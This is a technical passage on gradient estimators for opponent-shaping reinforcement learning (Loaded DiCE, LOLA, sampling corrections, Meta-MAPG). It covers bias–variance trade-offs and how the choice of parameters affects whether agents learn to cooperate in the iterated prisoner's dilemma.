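Differentiating $J_\lambda$ once gives each action's score times its advantage, without any factor of $\lambda$. In the mixed derivative, a pair of moves $d$ rounds apart has weight $\lambda^d$. At $\lambda=1$ every pair has full weight, and the estimator is unbiased if the advantages are. At $\lambda=0$ only same-round pairs remain, which gives LVC with advantages in place of returns. Between these values, pairs further apart get less weight. At step 100, the coefficient whose variance is 199 when $\lambda=1$ has a variance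 of about 9.5 at $\lambda=0.9$, 1.7 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.

In the two-round game, the relevant moves are one round apart, so the estimate is multiplied by $\lambda$. The results below use an exact value function and are for the entry whose true value is 1.92. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true value, so it includes both bias and noise.

| $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation, one game | Typical error, one game | Typical error, 64 games |
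|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.24 |

With a single game, $\lambda=0.5$ gives the smallest error. With $N$ games, the best value is $N/(N+1)$, which is above 0.98 for 64 games. The reduction in variance from a low $\lambda$ outweighs the bias only when the estimates are very noisy compared with the true derivative. Such noise is more likely in a long game with neural networks than in this small one.

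The same scaling occurs at the usual starting point of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where both players cooperate half the time in every state. A move then affects the state of the next round but not of any later round, because the next moves are coin flips whatever the state. Every pair of moves that contributes on average is therefore exactly one round apart, and Loaded DiCE's expected mixed derivative is $\lambda$ times the true one. For LOLA's published rule, this is the same as multiplying the look-ahead rate by $\lambda$. In the two-round game, for example, the agent learns to reward cooperation only if the rate exceeds $0.125/\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ could therefore make the effective rate low enough to end in mutual defection, even if the configured rate looks high enough. Once the policies have become more structured, $\lambda$ also weakens long chains of replies more than short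 ones, so changing the rate no longer reproduces its effect.

### Telling the two biases apart

Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ trade bias for variance, but their biases have different causes and an experimenter can detect them separately. When $\tau$ is below 1, a wrong value function can bias derivatives of every order. This bias shrinks as the value function improves and disappears at $\tau=1$. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 does not affect first derivatives but can bias all higher ones, and neither a better value function nor a larger batch reduces that bias.

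So an agent could have perfect value estimates, an accurate estimate of its own gradient and thousands of games per update, and still badly underestimate how its behaviour affects the opponent's next step. Finding this error requires comparing the estimated second derivatives with exact ones, or varying $\lambda$ and checking whether the average estimate changes.

### The experiments on random decision problems

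Farquhar and colleagues first tested Loaded DiCE on small random Markov decision processes, which are single-agent environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each had five states, four actions per state, and a discount factor of 0.95. The transition probabilities were random, and the rewards depended only on the state and came from a normal distribution with mean 5. A matrix formula like the one for the iterated prisoner's dilemma gives the exact value, and differentiating it gives the exact derivatives.

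They compared four estimators by the correlation between estimated and true derivatives, up to the third order, as the batch size grew. With the exact value function, $\tau=0$ and $\lambda=1$, Loaded DiCE approached the true derivatives with much smaller batches than the original DiCE or DiCE with the baseline from Mao and colleagues. LVC had low variance, but beyond the first order its bias kept it from converging to the true values.

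These conditions favour advantages. With rewards that average 5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the typical return is about 100, most of which is a constant that carries no information about which action is better. An exact value function removes this constant and all the noise from later rewards, but an agent in training would have to learn it from the same kind of data. To save computation, the researchers evaluated higher derivatives only along the first parameter, so the second-order comparison covers only one row of the Hessian.

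Two further tests varied $\tau$ and $\lambda$ separately, using 200 batches per setting and 512 episodes of 50 steps per batch. For $\tau$, the researchers simulated an imperfect value function by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the true values. Low $\tau$ gave low variance and high bias for every order of derivative. For $\lambda$, they used the exact value function and $\tau=0$, so any bias came from $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ did not affect first derivatives, but for second and third derivatives, higher $\lambda$ gave lower bias and higher variance.

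The trade-off had an outlier at $\lambda=0.75$ for the third derivative. Farquhar and colleagues note that neither bias nor variance has to change steadily with $\lambda$. Such outliers were rarer for second derivatives, and seemed to come from particular random environments.

### The experiments on continuous control

In the second set of experiments, an agent trained with MAML controlled Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Tasks differed in running direction in one problem, CheetahDir, and in target speed in the other, CheetahVel. A neural network with 100 units per hidden layer had to learn initial parameters that one gradient step could adapt to a new task.

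Each update of the initial parameters used 40 sampled tasks, with 20 episodes of each. The inner gradient step used Loaded DiCE with a step size of 0.1, and the outer step used an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. The discount factor was 0.97, and the value functions were linear and fitted to each batch. Farquhar and colleagues first tried a range of values for $\tau$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, then a range for $\lambda$ with the best $\tau$ they had found.

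In CheetahDir, performance was poor when $\tau$ was too high, which the paper attributes to variance. In CheetahVel, $\tau$ mattered less. The unbiased setting, $\lambda=1$, was too noisy in both problems. In CheetahVel, a low but non-zero $\lambda$ made learning noticeably faster than $\lambda=0$, though final performance was similar. This fits the observation that the omitted terms become small near an optimum, so including them there makes little difference.

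The search was sequential, so it could have missed a combination such as a high $\lambda$ with a lower $\tau$. The best $\tau$ at $\lambda=0$ may not be the best at $\lambda=1$, where the estimates are already noisier. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the unbiased setting may become more useful with better value functions. The preprint has an unfilled placeholder where the number of runs should be, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

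Neither set of experiments tests opponent shaping. The random decision problems have one agent, so they have no mixed derivative between two learners. In the Cheetah problems, the agent differentiates through its own learning step, and the terms that $\lambda$ suppresses only improve its estimate of that step's outcome. For a LOLA agent, the same terms carry nearly all the information about reciprocity. A $\lambda$ near 0 did well enough in CheetahVel, but it would remove the shaping term from a LOLA agent that starts with random play in the prisoner's dilemma. A later method, Rational Policy Gradient, does use Loaded DiCE between learning agents. Choosing $\lambda$ for LOLA would require varying it together with the look-ahead rate, since an agent that cooperates more at a higher $\lambda$ may simply be responding to a stronger shaping term.

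## 2018 to 2022: the bias left by an estimated opponent step

An agent can have an unbiased estimate of every derivative it needs and still compute a biased shaping update. In LOLA-DiCE, the agent estimates the opponent's next step from a finite batch of games, then evaluates its own return at the parameters this step produces. The estimated step is right on average, but if the return is a curved function of the opponent's parameters, the effects of overshooting and undershooting do not cancel. This error is plug-in bias, which Liu and colleagues call compositional bias. It remains even when $\lambda=1$ and the value function is exact.

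### A noisy step in a curved return

Suppose the opponent has a single parameter $x$ and the shaping agent's return is $V(x)=-x^2/2$. Let $g$ be the opponent's true gradient, $\hat g$ its estimate from $N$ games, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a one-game estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x+\eta\hat g)\big]=V(x+\eta g)-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{2N}.$$

With a look-ahead rate of 1 and a variance of 16, the average return is 0.125 too low with 64 games and 0.002 too low with 4,000. For other smooth returns the shift is approximately $\eta^2\sigma^2V''/(2N)$, so it is zero if the return is linear in the opponent's parameters, as in the two-round prisoner's dilemma.

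A constant shift would not affect learning, because a constant has no gradient. But the noise in the opponent's estimate depends on how the shaping agent plays. In the two-round game with all probabilities at one half, the opponent's one-game gradient estimate has a variance of 12.2. If the shaping agent always rewards cooperation ($a=1$), the variance falls to 5.7, since an opponent that cooperates then always gets the same second reward. With the curved return above, a rate of 1 and 64 games, this reduction alone would raise the average return by 0.05. The plug-in shift therefore adds

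$$-\frac{\eta^2}{2N}\nabla_{\theta^1}\sigma^2$$

to the gradient, which gives the agent a reason to be predictable even if that leaves the opponent's expected step unchanged.

### Two objectives for a shaping agent

Whether this shift counts as an error depends on what the agent is trying to improve. Write $D$ for the batch of games from which the opponent learns. There are two candidates:

$$J_{\text{exact}}=V^1\big(\theta^1,\theta^2+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g(D)]\big),\qquad J_{\text{noisy}}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\eta\,\hat g(D))\big].$$

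$J_{\text{exact}}$ is the return after the step the opponent would take with unlimited data, and $J_{\text{noisy}}$ is the average return after the steps it actually takes. The shift of −0.125 is a bias relative to $J_{\text{exact}}$, but it correctly accounts for the opponent's errors if the objective is $J_{\text{noisy}}$.

If the real opponent learns from batches of 64 games, $J_{\text{noisy}}$ with $N=64$ describes its learning better than $J_{\text{exact}}$ does. If the opponent learns from 4,000 games and the shaping agent simulates only 64, most of the simulated noise is absent from the opponent's learning, and $J_{\text{exact}}$ is more accurate.

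### The sampling correction

The two objectives need different gradients. $J_{\text{noisy}}$ is a sum over possible batches, each weighted by its probability, and $\theta^1$ affects both the return and that probability. Differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J_{\text{noisy}}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+V^1\sum_{\text{games in }D}\ \sum_l\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_l|s_l)\Big],$$

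where $V^1$ is the return after the step and its gradient treats the opponent's new parameters as fixed. Vuorio and colleagues call the second term the sampling correction. It makes agent 1's actions more likely if the opponent, after learning from them, plays in a way that benefits agent 1.

The formula has no derivative of $\hat g(D)$ because, for a naive opponent, $\hat g(D)$ does not contain $\theta^1$ once the games are recorded. Ordinary code lost the shaping term for the same reason. Here the zero derivative is correct, because the sampling correction accounts for all of agent 1's influence on the opponent. The formula also needs no second derivatives, a property that later methods such as COALA-PG exploit.

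The two-round game confirms this. Suppose the opponent learns from one game, with $q$ as its parameter and a rate low enough to keep $q$ between 0 and 1. If it cooperates and the shaping agent then cooperates, its gradient estimate is −2 and the score for $a$ is +2. If the shaping agent defects instead, they are −5.84 and −2. Each case has probability 1/4, and $V^1$ rises by 2 per unit of $q$, so the correction averages

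$$\tfrac14\cdot2\cdot2\eta(-2)+\tfrac14\cdot(-2)\cdot2\eta(-5.84)=3.84\eta,$$

which is the shaping term found earlier. The same holds in general for small steps: replacing $V^1$ by its first-order expansion turns the average correction into $\eta$ times the mixed second derivative times $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$. The sampling correction and the DiCE-estimated shaping term are therefore alternatives. An agent that used both would double its shaping term, to $7.68\eta$ in this game.

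The gradients of $J_{\text{noisy}}$ and $J_{\text{exact}}$ differ for larger steps when the return is curved. If the shaping agent's return in this game were $-q^2/2$, the gradient of $J_{\text{noisy}}$ for $a$ would exceed that of $J_{\text{exact}}$ by $5.6\eta^2/N$. The gradient obtained by differentiating through a DiCE-estimated step would exceed it by $9.3\eta^2/N$ on average, because the estimated step and its estimated derivative come from the same games. LOLA-DiCE therefore does not exactly follow either objective, though both gaps are inversely proportional to the batch size $N$.

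### Why the correction is so noisy

The correction multiplies one return by the sum of the scores from every game in the opponent's batch. A larger batch makes the opponent's step more accurate, but it also adds more scores to the sum, and each game contributes a smaller share of the step. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the variance therefore grows with the size of this batch.

The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated shaping term for $a$ in the original two-round game at a look-ahead rate of 0.05, where the true value is 0.19. The standard deviations are for a shaping agent that can exactly evaluate its return after each step.

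| Games in the opponent's batch | DiCE | Sampling correction with a constant baseline | Sampling correction without a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 51 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 400 |

Subtracting the average return stops the noise from growing, but adding more games to each batch does not reduce it. Only repeating the whole experiment, with a new batch and a new opponent step each time, reduces the noise. With 64 games per batch, the agent would need about 160 repetitions, or 10,000 games, to match the precision that DiCE gets from one batch.

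Vuorio and colleagues show that using a value function trained on the opponent's batch as the baseline biases the correction, because the baseline then depends on the same actions whose scores it multiplies. A constant baseline fixed in advance avoids this problem.

### The dispute over MAML

Researchers first argued over this term in meta-learning. A MAML agent's initial parameters are the starting point of its learning step, and they also determine which data it learns from. The original algorithm did not account for the effect on the data.

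Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, derived a gradient that includes this effect. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made the same objection to MAML and added the missing term in an algorithm called E-MAML. The term credits the initial policy for collecting data that lead to a good update, even if its return in those first games is low.

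*DiCE* made a different criticism of MAML's code, that differentiating the first-order estimator again loses the squared-score part of the Hessian. To first order in the step size, this criticism and E-MAML's concern the same missing quantity, because expanding E-MAML's added term for a small step also produces the squared-score part. *DiCE* restores it inside the derivative of the step, while E-MAML restores it by differentiating the probability of the data.

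This explains why Vuorio and colleagues claim that estimating the expected Hessian "always adds bias". They assume that the learner takes a noisy step and that the agent wants the gradient of $J_{\text{noisy}}$. Ordinary differentiation of the recorded step is then correct, as long as the agent also includes the sampling correction. They acknowledge that the expected Hessian would make sense if the learner took the expected step.

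They tested this on bandits, one-move tasks in which a learner chooses among 30 options with unknown average rewards. The meta-learner set one learning rate for the first eight updates and another for the remaining 21. Each update used data from ten choices. For an unbiased reference, they changed the rates slightly and measured the change in return. From nine starting points, the gradient with the sampling correction led to the same local optimum as the reference. DiCE and ordinary differentiation without the correction both drifted away from that optimum.

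In a small gridworld, where the meta-learner controlled how much a neural-network agent explored, the correction seemed to help when the meta-gradient was taken through few updates, but it made learning very slow with more. Neither experiment had a second agent whose learning the first could shape, which limits how far the advice applies to opponent shaping. Without the correction, ordinary differentiation still gives part of the meta-gradient in the bandit task, but it gives no shaping term in LOLA.

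The correction is also easy to implement incorrectly. Vuorio and colleagues note that E-MAML implementations, including the published code, divide it by the batch size, although the E-MAML paper gives no reason to. Dividing reduces the noise, but in LOLA with 64 games per batch it would also shrink the shaping term to 1/64 of its proper size, probably too small to produce cooperation.

Liu and colleagues replied to an earlier workshop version of this argument. They agreed that the corrected estimator is unbiased for MAML with sampled steps, but defended the expected step because its gradient is less noisy and had worked better in experiments. They also questioned whether the argument applies to LOLA. MAML can restart learning from the same initial parameters many times, whereas a LOLA agent meets its opponent in one continuing run and cannot observe the future learning that its choices affect.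 They consider the right objective for that setting an open question.

### Meta-MAPG

The sampling correction also appears in a method for opponent shaping. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that meets a new opponent and must do well while both keep learning. Their method, Meta-MAPG, trains the agent's initial parameters for this purpose. The gradient multiplies the return after the updates by the sum of three terms:

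- The current-policy term contains the scores of the agent's actions in the first batch of games.
- The own-learning term accounts for the effect of the initial parameters on the agent's own later policies.
- The peer-learning term accounts for their effect on the opponent's later policies, as LOLA's shaping term does.

The method of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues call Meta-PG, has no peer-learning term. To show why this matters, Kim and colleagues use a game in which the agent earns $xy$ and its opponent $-xy$, where each controls one number. Suppose the opponent starts at $y=1$ and both take one gradient step of size 0.5. The agent's return afterwards is

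$$(x+0.5)(1-0.5x).$$

The best starting point is $x=0.75$, which earns 0.78. Meta-PG accounts for the agent's own step but treats the opponent's new position as fixed, so it computes a gradient of $1-0.5x$ and settles at $x=2$. From that point, the opponent steps to zero and the agent earns nothing, less than the 0.5 it would have earned from $x=0$. No estimator could correct this error, because the game involves no sampling.

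When the learning steps are sampled, the current-policy term becomes the sampling correction, because it multiplies a later return by the scores of the first batch. It already includes the agent's influence on a naive opponent, so a peer-learning term computed with DiCE counts much of that influence a second time. Kim and colleagues compute the peer-learning term this way. Their theorem does not separate sampled steps from expected ones, since it averages over sampled games but defines each learning step by the expected gradient.

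In the experiments, removing either the own-learning or the peer-learning term clearly reduced performance. This does not rule out double counting, because the current-policy term may be too noisy to be sufficient on its own. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with 64 games between updates, Meta-MAPG's total reward over all updates was 13.8, compared with 6.1 for Meta-PG. Its agents cooperated at first and then exploited opponents that were learning to cooperate, so a better shaping gradient did not produce mutual cooperation.

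Kim and colleagues also varied the number of games between updates. Fewer games generally lowered Meta-MAPG's total reward. They attribute this to noisier policy updates, which make the opponent's future policy harder to anticipate and influence. The agent's own updates also became noisier, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise in the opponent's updates.

### Bounds on the bias

Liu and colleagues take $J_{\text{exact}}$ as the target and identify two sources of bias. Compositional bias comes from evaluating the return at a noisy step. Hessian bias comes from wrong second derivatives of the learner's objective. For LOLA, the Hessian involved is the opponent's own, which enters only with two or more look-ahead steps.

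For compositional bias after $K$ steps, they prove a bound of

$$C_0\big((1+\eta c)^K-1\big)\frac{\sigma}{c\sqrt N},$$

where $C_0$ limits how fast the outer function can change and $c$ limits how fast the learner's gradient can change. With a small look-ahead rate this is about $C_0K\eta\sigma/\sqrt N$, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps and their size.

The abstract gives a rate proportional to $K\eta^K$, which does not follow from this bound. With $\eta=0.1$, going from one step to five would reduce $K\eta^K$ from 0.1 to 0.00005, but the factor $(1+\eta c)^K-1$ in the proved bound rises from 0.1 to 0.61 when $c=1$. The bound is safer to rely on because every noisy step adds to the error.

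The bound also understates the benefit of larger batches. Going from 64 games to 4,000 reduces the bound by a factor of 8, but reduces the bias in the quadratic example by a factor of 62. The bound falls more slowly because it covers the average size of the error, where overshoots and undershoots add up, whereas in the bias they cancel to first order. The bound on the full gradient is even looser because, with several steps, it contains a term proportional to $K-1$ that remains even with unlimited data and exact derivatives.

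### What more look-ahead steps change

If the opponent's gradient is the same everywhere, each look-ahead step adds independent noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/N$. After $K$ steps, the variance of the opponent's parameters and the plug-in shift are both $K$ times as large as after one step. A single step at rate $K\eta$ gives the same shift if it uses the same total number of games, so splitting the step makes no difference.

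Curvature in the opponent's own return changes how errors accumulate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance after ten steps is 10 times that of a single step if the opponent's gradient is constant. If the gradient falls by 1 per unit of the parameter, as it might near the opponent's optimum, later steps partly undo earlier errors and the factor is 4.6. If the gradient rises by 1 per unit, later steps amplify earlier errors and the factor is 27.

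With several steps, errors in the Hessian also matter. Liu and colleagues tested a meta-learner that adjusted another agent's rewards in random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. With one step, ordinary differentiation and the LVC estimator performed similarly. With five, LVC's estimates still correlated fairly well with the exact gradient, but those from ordinary differentiation correlated poorly. A LOLA agent could use LVC for the opponent's own Hessian, but not for the mixed derivative.

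Looking further ahead reduces a different bias, which comes from ignoring what happens after the last step. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured meta-gradients against a reference that looked 40 steps ahead, and found that differentiating through more steps lowered this bias and raised variance. A LOLA agent with one look-ahead step likewise misses any effect that appears only after its opponent has learned for longer. More look-ahead steps capture more of these effects, but they also increase variance and usually plug-in bias.

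### Which error dominates in practice

Liu and colleagues compared bias and noise directly by training LOLA-DiCE in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They used one look-ahead step at a rate of 0.3, 100-round games and 500 updates. They averaged over ten random seeds because the code they started from used only one, and its results varied greatly with the seed.

Learning failed when agents estimated the opponent's step from 128 games but succeeded when they used 1,024. The success that *DiCE* reported with batches of 64 therefore looks less general, although that experiment used a look-ahead rate of 1, longer games and a higher learning rate.

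A larger batch reduces both plug-in bias and the noise in the second derivatives, so the researchers separated the two. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_h$ are two estimates of the opponent's new parameters and $\bot$ is the stop-gradient function, then

$$\bot(\theta_c)+\theta_h-\bot(\theta_h)$$

has the value of $\theta_c$ and the derivatives of $\theta_h$. They could therefore improve the estimated step while leaving its derivatives noisy, or the reverse. Both changes raised returns, but less noisy derivatives helped more, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this variance is the main problem in LOLA-DiCE. Reusing earlier games, with weights to correct for changes in the policies, also improved returns.

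The result is consistent with how the two errors scale. Relative to the shaping term, the noise in the mixed derivative is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ at any look-ahead rate $\eta$, while the plug-in bias is proportional to $\eta/N$. Noise is therefore the larger error in any single update at moderate look-ahead rates and reasonable batch sizes.

Over many updates, the bias can exceed the noise, because only the noise averages out. If the bias is $b/N$ with $N$ games per batch, and the noise in one update is $s/\sqrt N$, then after $U$ updates near the same policy the averaged noise is $s/\sqrt{NU}$. The bias is larger once $U$ exceeds $Ns^2/b^2$. In the two-round game with the return $-q^2/2$ and a look-ahead rate of 0.05, this takes about 660 updates with 64 games per batch and about 41,000 updates with 4,000 games. Plug-in bias is therefore most likely to matter when batches are small,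 the look-ahead rate is high and the policy changes slowly.

The bias also depends on how the opponent's policy is parameterized. With the original payoffs of the two-round game, the bias is zero if the opponent's parameter is its probability of cooperating, $q$. If the parameter is instead $\theta$, with $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the return is curved in $\theta$, and the average return shifts by about −0.0002 at $q=0.9$ with a look-ahead rate of 1 and 64 games. The two opponents play identically and differ only in their parameters, though the shift is tiny in so short a game.

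## 2022: why equal policies can receive different LOLA updates

Plug-in bias shrinks as an agent plays more games. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of parameters affects even LOLA agents with exact derivatives, and can determine whether they learn to cooperate. A better estimator cannot remove this effect, because DiCE and its successors estimate derivatives with respect to whatever parameters the programmer chose.

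### What a change of parameters does to a gradient step

Suppose that a vector $\theta$ determines an agent's policy, but the program stores a different vector $\phi$, with $\theta=Q\phi$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. Both vectors can express exactly the same policies. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $Q^{\top}\nabla_\theta V$, so a gradient step changes $\phi$ by $\delta Q^{\top}\nabla_\theta V$. This moves $\theta$ by

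$$\Delta\theta=Q\,\Delta\phi=\delta\,QQ^{\top}\nabla_\theta V .$$

An agent that stored $\theta$ itself would have moved by $\delta\nabla_\theta V$. One factor of $Q$ comes from computing the gradient and the other from translating the step back into $\theta$. If $\theta=3\phi$, for example, the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is three times as large and each unit of $\phi$ moves $\theta$ three times as far, so the step in $\theta$ is nine times as long.

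The matrix $M = QQ^{\top}$ is invertible because $Q$ is, so $M\nabla_\theta V$ is zero only where $\nabla_\theta V$ is zero. A naive learner's stationary points, where its update is zero, are therefore the same for every $Q$. But $M$ can change the direction and length of the steps, so if a game has several stationary points, the same starting policy may lead to different ones for different $Q$.

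LOLA has a matrix for each agent. Written in terms of $\theta$, the published rule becomes

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,M_1\Big[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,M_2\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\Big].$$

Agent 1's matrix multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects the path but not the stationary points. The opponent's matrix, $M_2$, is inside the shaping term because the look-ahead step is a gradient step in the opponent's parameters. A LOLA agent stops where its own gradient and the shaping term cancel, so changing $M_2$ moves that point.

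### A game with one number per player

A game in which each agent controls a single number shows the effect:

$$V^1=-\tfrac12(\theta^1)^2+\theta^2,\qquad V^2=-\tfrac12(\theta^2-\theta^1)^2 .$$

Agent 1 wants to keep $\theta^1$ near zero but benefits when $\theta^2$ is large, and agent 2 wants to match agent 1. The mixed derivative of $V^2$ is 1, and so is the derivative of $V^1$ with respect to $\theta^2$. If the opponent stores $\phi^2$ with $\theta^2=k\phi^2$, agent 1's update is

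$$\delta\,(-\theta^1+\eta k^2),$$

and it settles at $\theta^1=\eta k^2$. The published, Taylor and direct versions of LOLA all give this result, because $V^1$ is linear in $\theta^2$ and the dropped term is zero. The table uses a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Its last column gives agent 1's return once the opponent has matched it.

| Opponent's parameter | Naive agent 1 settles at | LOLA agent 1 settles at | Return to LOLA agent 1 |
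|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta^2=\phi^2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| $\theta^2=3\phi^2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.495 |

Rescaling agent 1's own parameter does not move either resting point, but it changes the size of each update. With $\delta=0.1$, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the resting point if $\theta^1=\phi^1$, and nine tenths if $\theta^1=3\phi^1$. If $\theta^1=5\phi^1$, the agent overshoots by more each time and never settles.

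With one parameter, tripling the opponent's scale has the same effect as raising the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to 0.9, so an experimenter could undo it by lowering the rate. But with several parameters, $M_2$ can stretch the step in some directions and shrink it in others, so no single rate corrects both distortions.

### Log-odds and neural networks

Most parameterizations are nonlinear. If $\theta=f(\phi)$, the Jacobian $J=\partial\theta/\partial\phi$ replaces $Q$ for small steps. The matrix $M=JJ^{\top}$ then changes during training.

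The tabular experiments store a probability $p$ as its log-odds, which gives $J=p(1-p)$ and $M=p^2(1-p)^2$, so $M$ is 0.0625 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0081 at $p=0.9$. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent starts to reward cooperation only if the look-ahead rate exceeds a threshold that depends on how the opponent stores its probability $q$ of cooperating. The table assumes that the agent does not yet reciprocate ($a=b$).

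| Opponent's probability of cooperating | Threshold if it stores $q$ | Threshold if it stores the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 27.8 |

At a rate of 0.2, a LOLA agent facing an opponent with $q=0.5$ learns to reward cooperation if the opponent stores the probability and learns to defect if it stores the log-odds, even though the two opponents play identically.

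Two neural networks with the same architecture and the same policy can have different $M$, because $M$ depends on the weights and many settings of the weights produce the same policy. The smallest example is a network that multiplies two weights, $\theta^2=wv$. Its Jacobian is $(v,w)$, so $M_2=v^2+w^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both give $\theta^2=1$, but $M_2$ is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. In the one-number game, agent 1's resting point is 0.2 with the first pair and 1.6 with the second.

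The difference persists during training. A small gradient step changes $w^2$ and $v^2$ by the same amount, so $w^2-v^2$ stays constant. If both agents learn in small steps from these starting points, agent 1 ends up at 0 against the first network and near 1.63 against the second.

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison with ordinary networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They applied one LOLA update, with the same settings, to each of two networks that had the same architecture and policy but different weights. The resulting cooperation probabilities were very different. Because the derivatives were exact, the difference can only come from the weights.

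### The one-step-memory experiment

A difference after one update need not last, so the researchers also ran complete training runs. The players remembered only the previous round, so the derivatives were exact. To vary the difficulty, the experiment used a cooperation factor $f$. If $c$ of the two players cooperate, each player receives

$$\frac{cf}{2}-1\ \text{ if it cooperated, or }\ \frac{cf}{2}\ \text{ if it defected.}$$

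The game is a social dilemma for $f$ between 1 and 2. At $f=4/3$, its payoffs match those of Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, up to scaling and an added constant.

A lower factor makes reciprocity harder to learn. Cooperating costs a player $1-f/2$ now, and the other player's cooperation is worth $f/2$ to it in the next round. Let $\Delta$ again be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate in return. Counting only the next round, cooperation pays if

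$$\Delta>\frac{2-f}{\gamma f}.$$

At $\gamma=0.96$, the required margin is 0.26 for $f=1.6$ and 0.85 for $f=1.1$. At the lower factor, a naive opponent therefore has an incentive to cooperate only if reciprocity is near-perfect.

The agents used three kinds of policy. Tabular policies stored one log-odds value for each of the five states. Transformed tabular policies also had five parameters, but an invertible matrix mixed them to produce the log-odds. Network policies received each player's last move as input. All policies started close to random.

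Zhao and colleagues tuned LOLA's learning rate and look-ahead rate in each setting and reported the best result, measured as the percentage of 20 runs that found tit-for-tat. A run counted if the agents cooperated with each other with high probability, earned more than 80% of the best possible average reward, and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. The researchers call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also report the average policies.

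With tuned settings, tabular LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run at every factor above 1. Its average policy matched tit-for-tat to two decimal places. LOLA with networks failed at the lower factors, as its average policies show:

| Factor $f$ | Margin required | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
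| 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

These are averages over runs, so the middle row probably combines runs that reciprocated with runs that defected. That row is for the standard prisoner's dilemma, where tabular LOLA succeeds every time.

Part of tabular LOLA's success also comes from how its policy is parameterized. Zhao and colleagues found that when policies are near random and the look-ahead rate is high enough, a LOLA update always raises the probability of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and lowers it otherwise. In a table, each state has its own parameter, so a large enough step in this direction leads almost directly to tit-for-tat. In a network, states share weights, so a step that lowers cooperation in one state can lower it in others too.

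### Why the transformed policies failed

LOLA with transformed policies did not find tit-for-tat at any factor, although the transformed parameters can represent it. The matrix explains much of this. Four of the five parameters work as before. The fifth sets the log-odds of cooperating after CD, when the agent cooperated and the opponent defected, but raising it by 1 also lowers the log-odds in each of the other four states by 2.

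Suppose a gradient step of size 1 taken directly on the log-odds would lower them by 1 in all five states. Raising the fifth parameter by 1 raises the log-odds after CD by 1 and lowers them by 2 in each of the other four states, so the parameter's gradient is $-1+2\times4=+7$. A step of size 1 on the parameters therefore raises the log-odds after CD by 7. In each of the other states, it lowers them by 1 directly and by 14 through the fifth parameter, for a total of 15.

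For factors up to 1.4, the agents learned to cooperate with probability 0.96 or 0.97 after CD and almost never otherwise. Two such agents both defect at the start and keep defecting.

At $f=1.6$ the averages were 0.87 after CD and 0.10 in every other state. This would fit two of the 20 runs having produced the opposite pattern, in which agents cooperate except after CD. Those agents would cooperate with each other but fail the tit-for-tat criterion, because they also cooperate after mutual defection. In both patterns, the probability after CD moves one way and the other four move the other way. The direction that $M$ stretches most has this form. $M$ lengthens a step in that direction by a factor of 17.9 and shrinks a step in another direction to 0.056 of its length. The ratio between these factors is more than 300, and tuning a single learning rate cannot compensate for it.

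Nobody would choose this deliberately awkward transformation for a practical agent, but it shows that LOLA's success depends on something other than the set of policies an agent can represent. The network result matters more in practice, though using a network changes several things at once, including which states share parameters.

### When the opponent's parameters are unknown

So far, the agents could read each other's parameters. With opponent modelling, an agent instead fits a model to the moves it has observed. Foerster and colleagues choose the parameters that make the opponent's recorded actions most likely,

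$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta^2}(u^2_t|s_t),$$

and use $\hat\theta^2$ in the LOLA update in place of the true parameters. They keep refitting the model to recent games because the opponent keeps learning.

This formula compares policies only by their behaviour. Sets of weights that give the same action probabilities fit the data equally well, so the set the agent finds depends on the initial weights and the fitting procedure. Each set can have a different $M_2$, so even unlimited data do not determine the LOLA update. Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA "ill-specified" in this setting.

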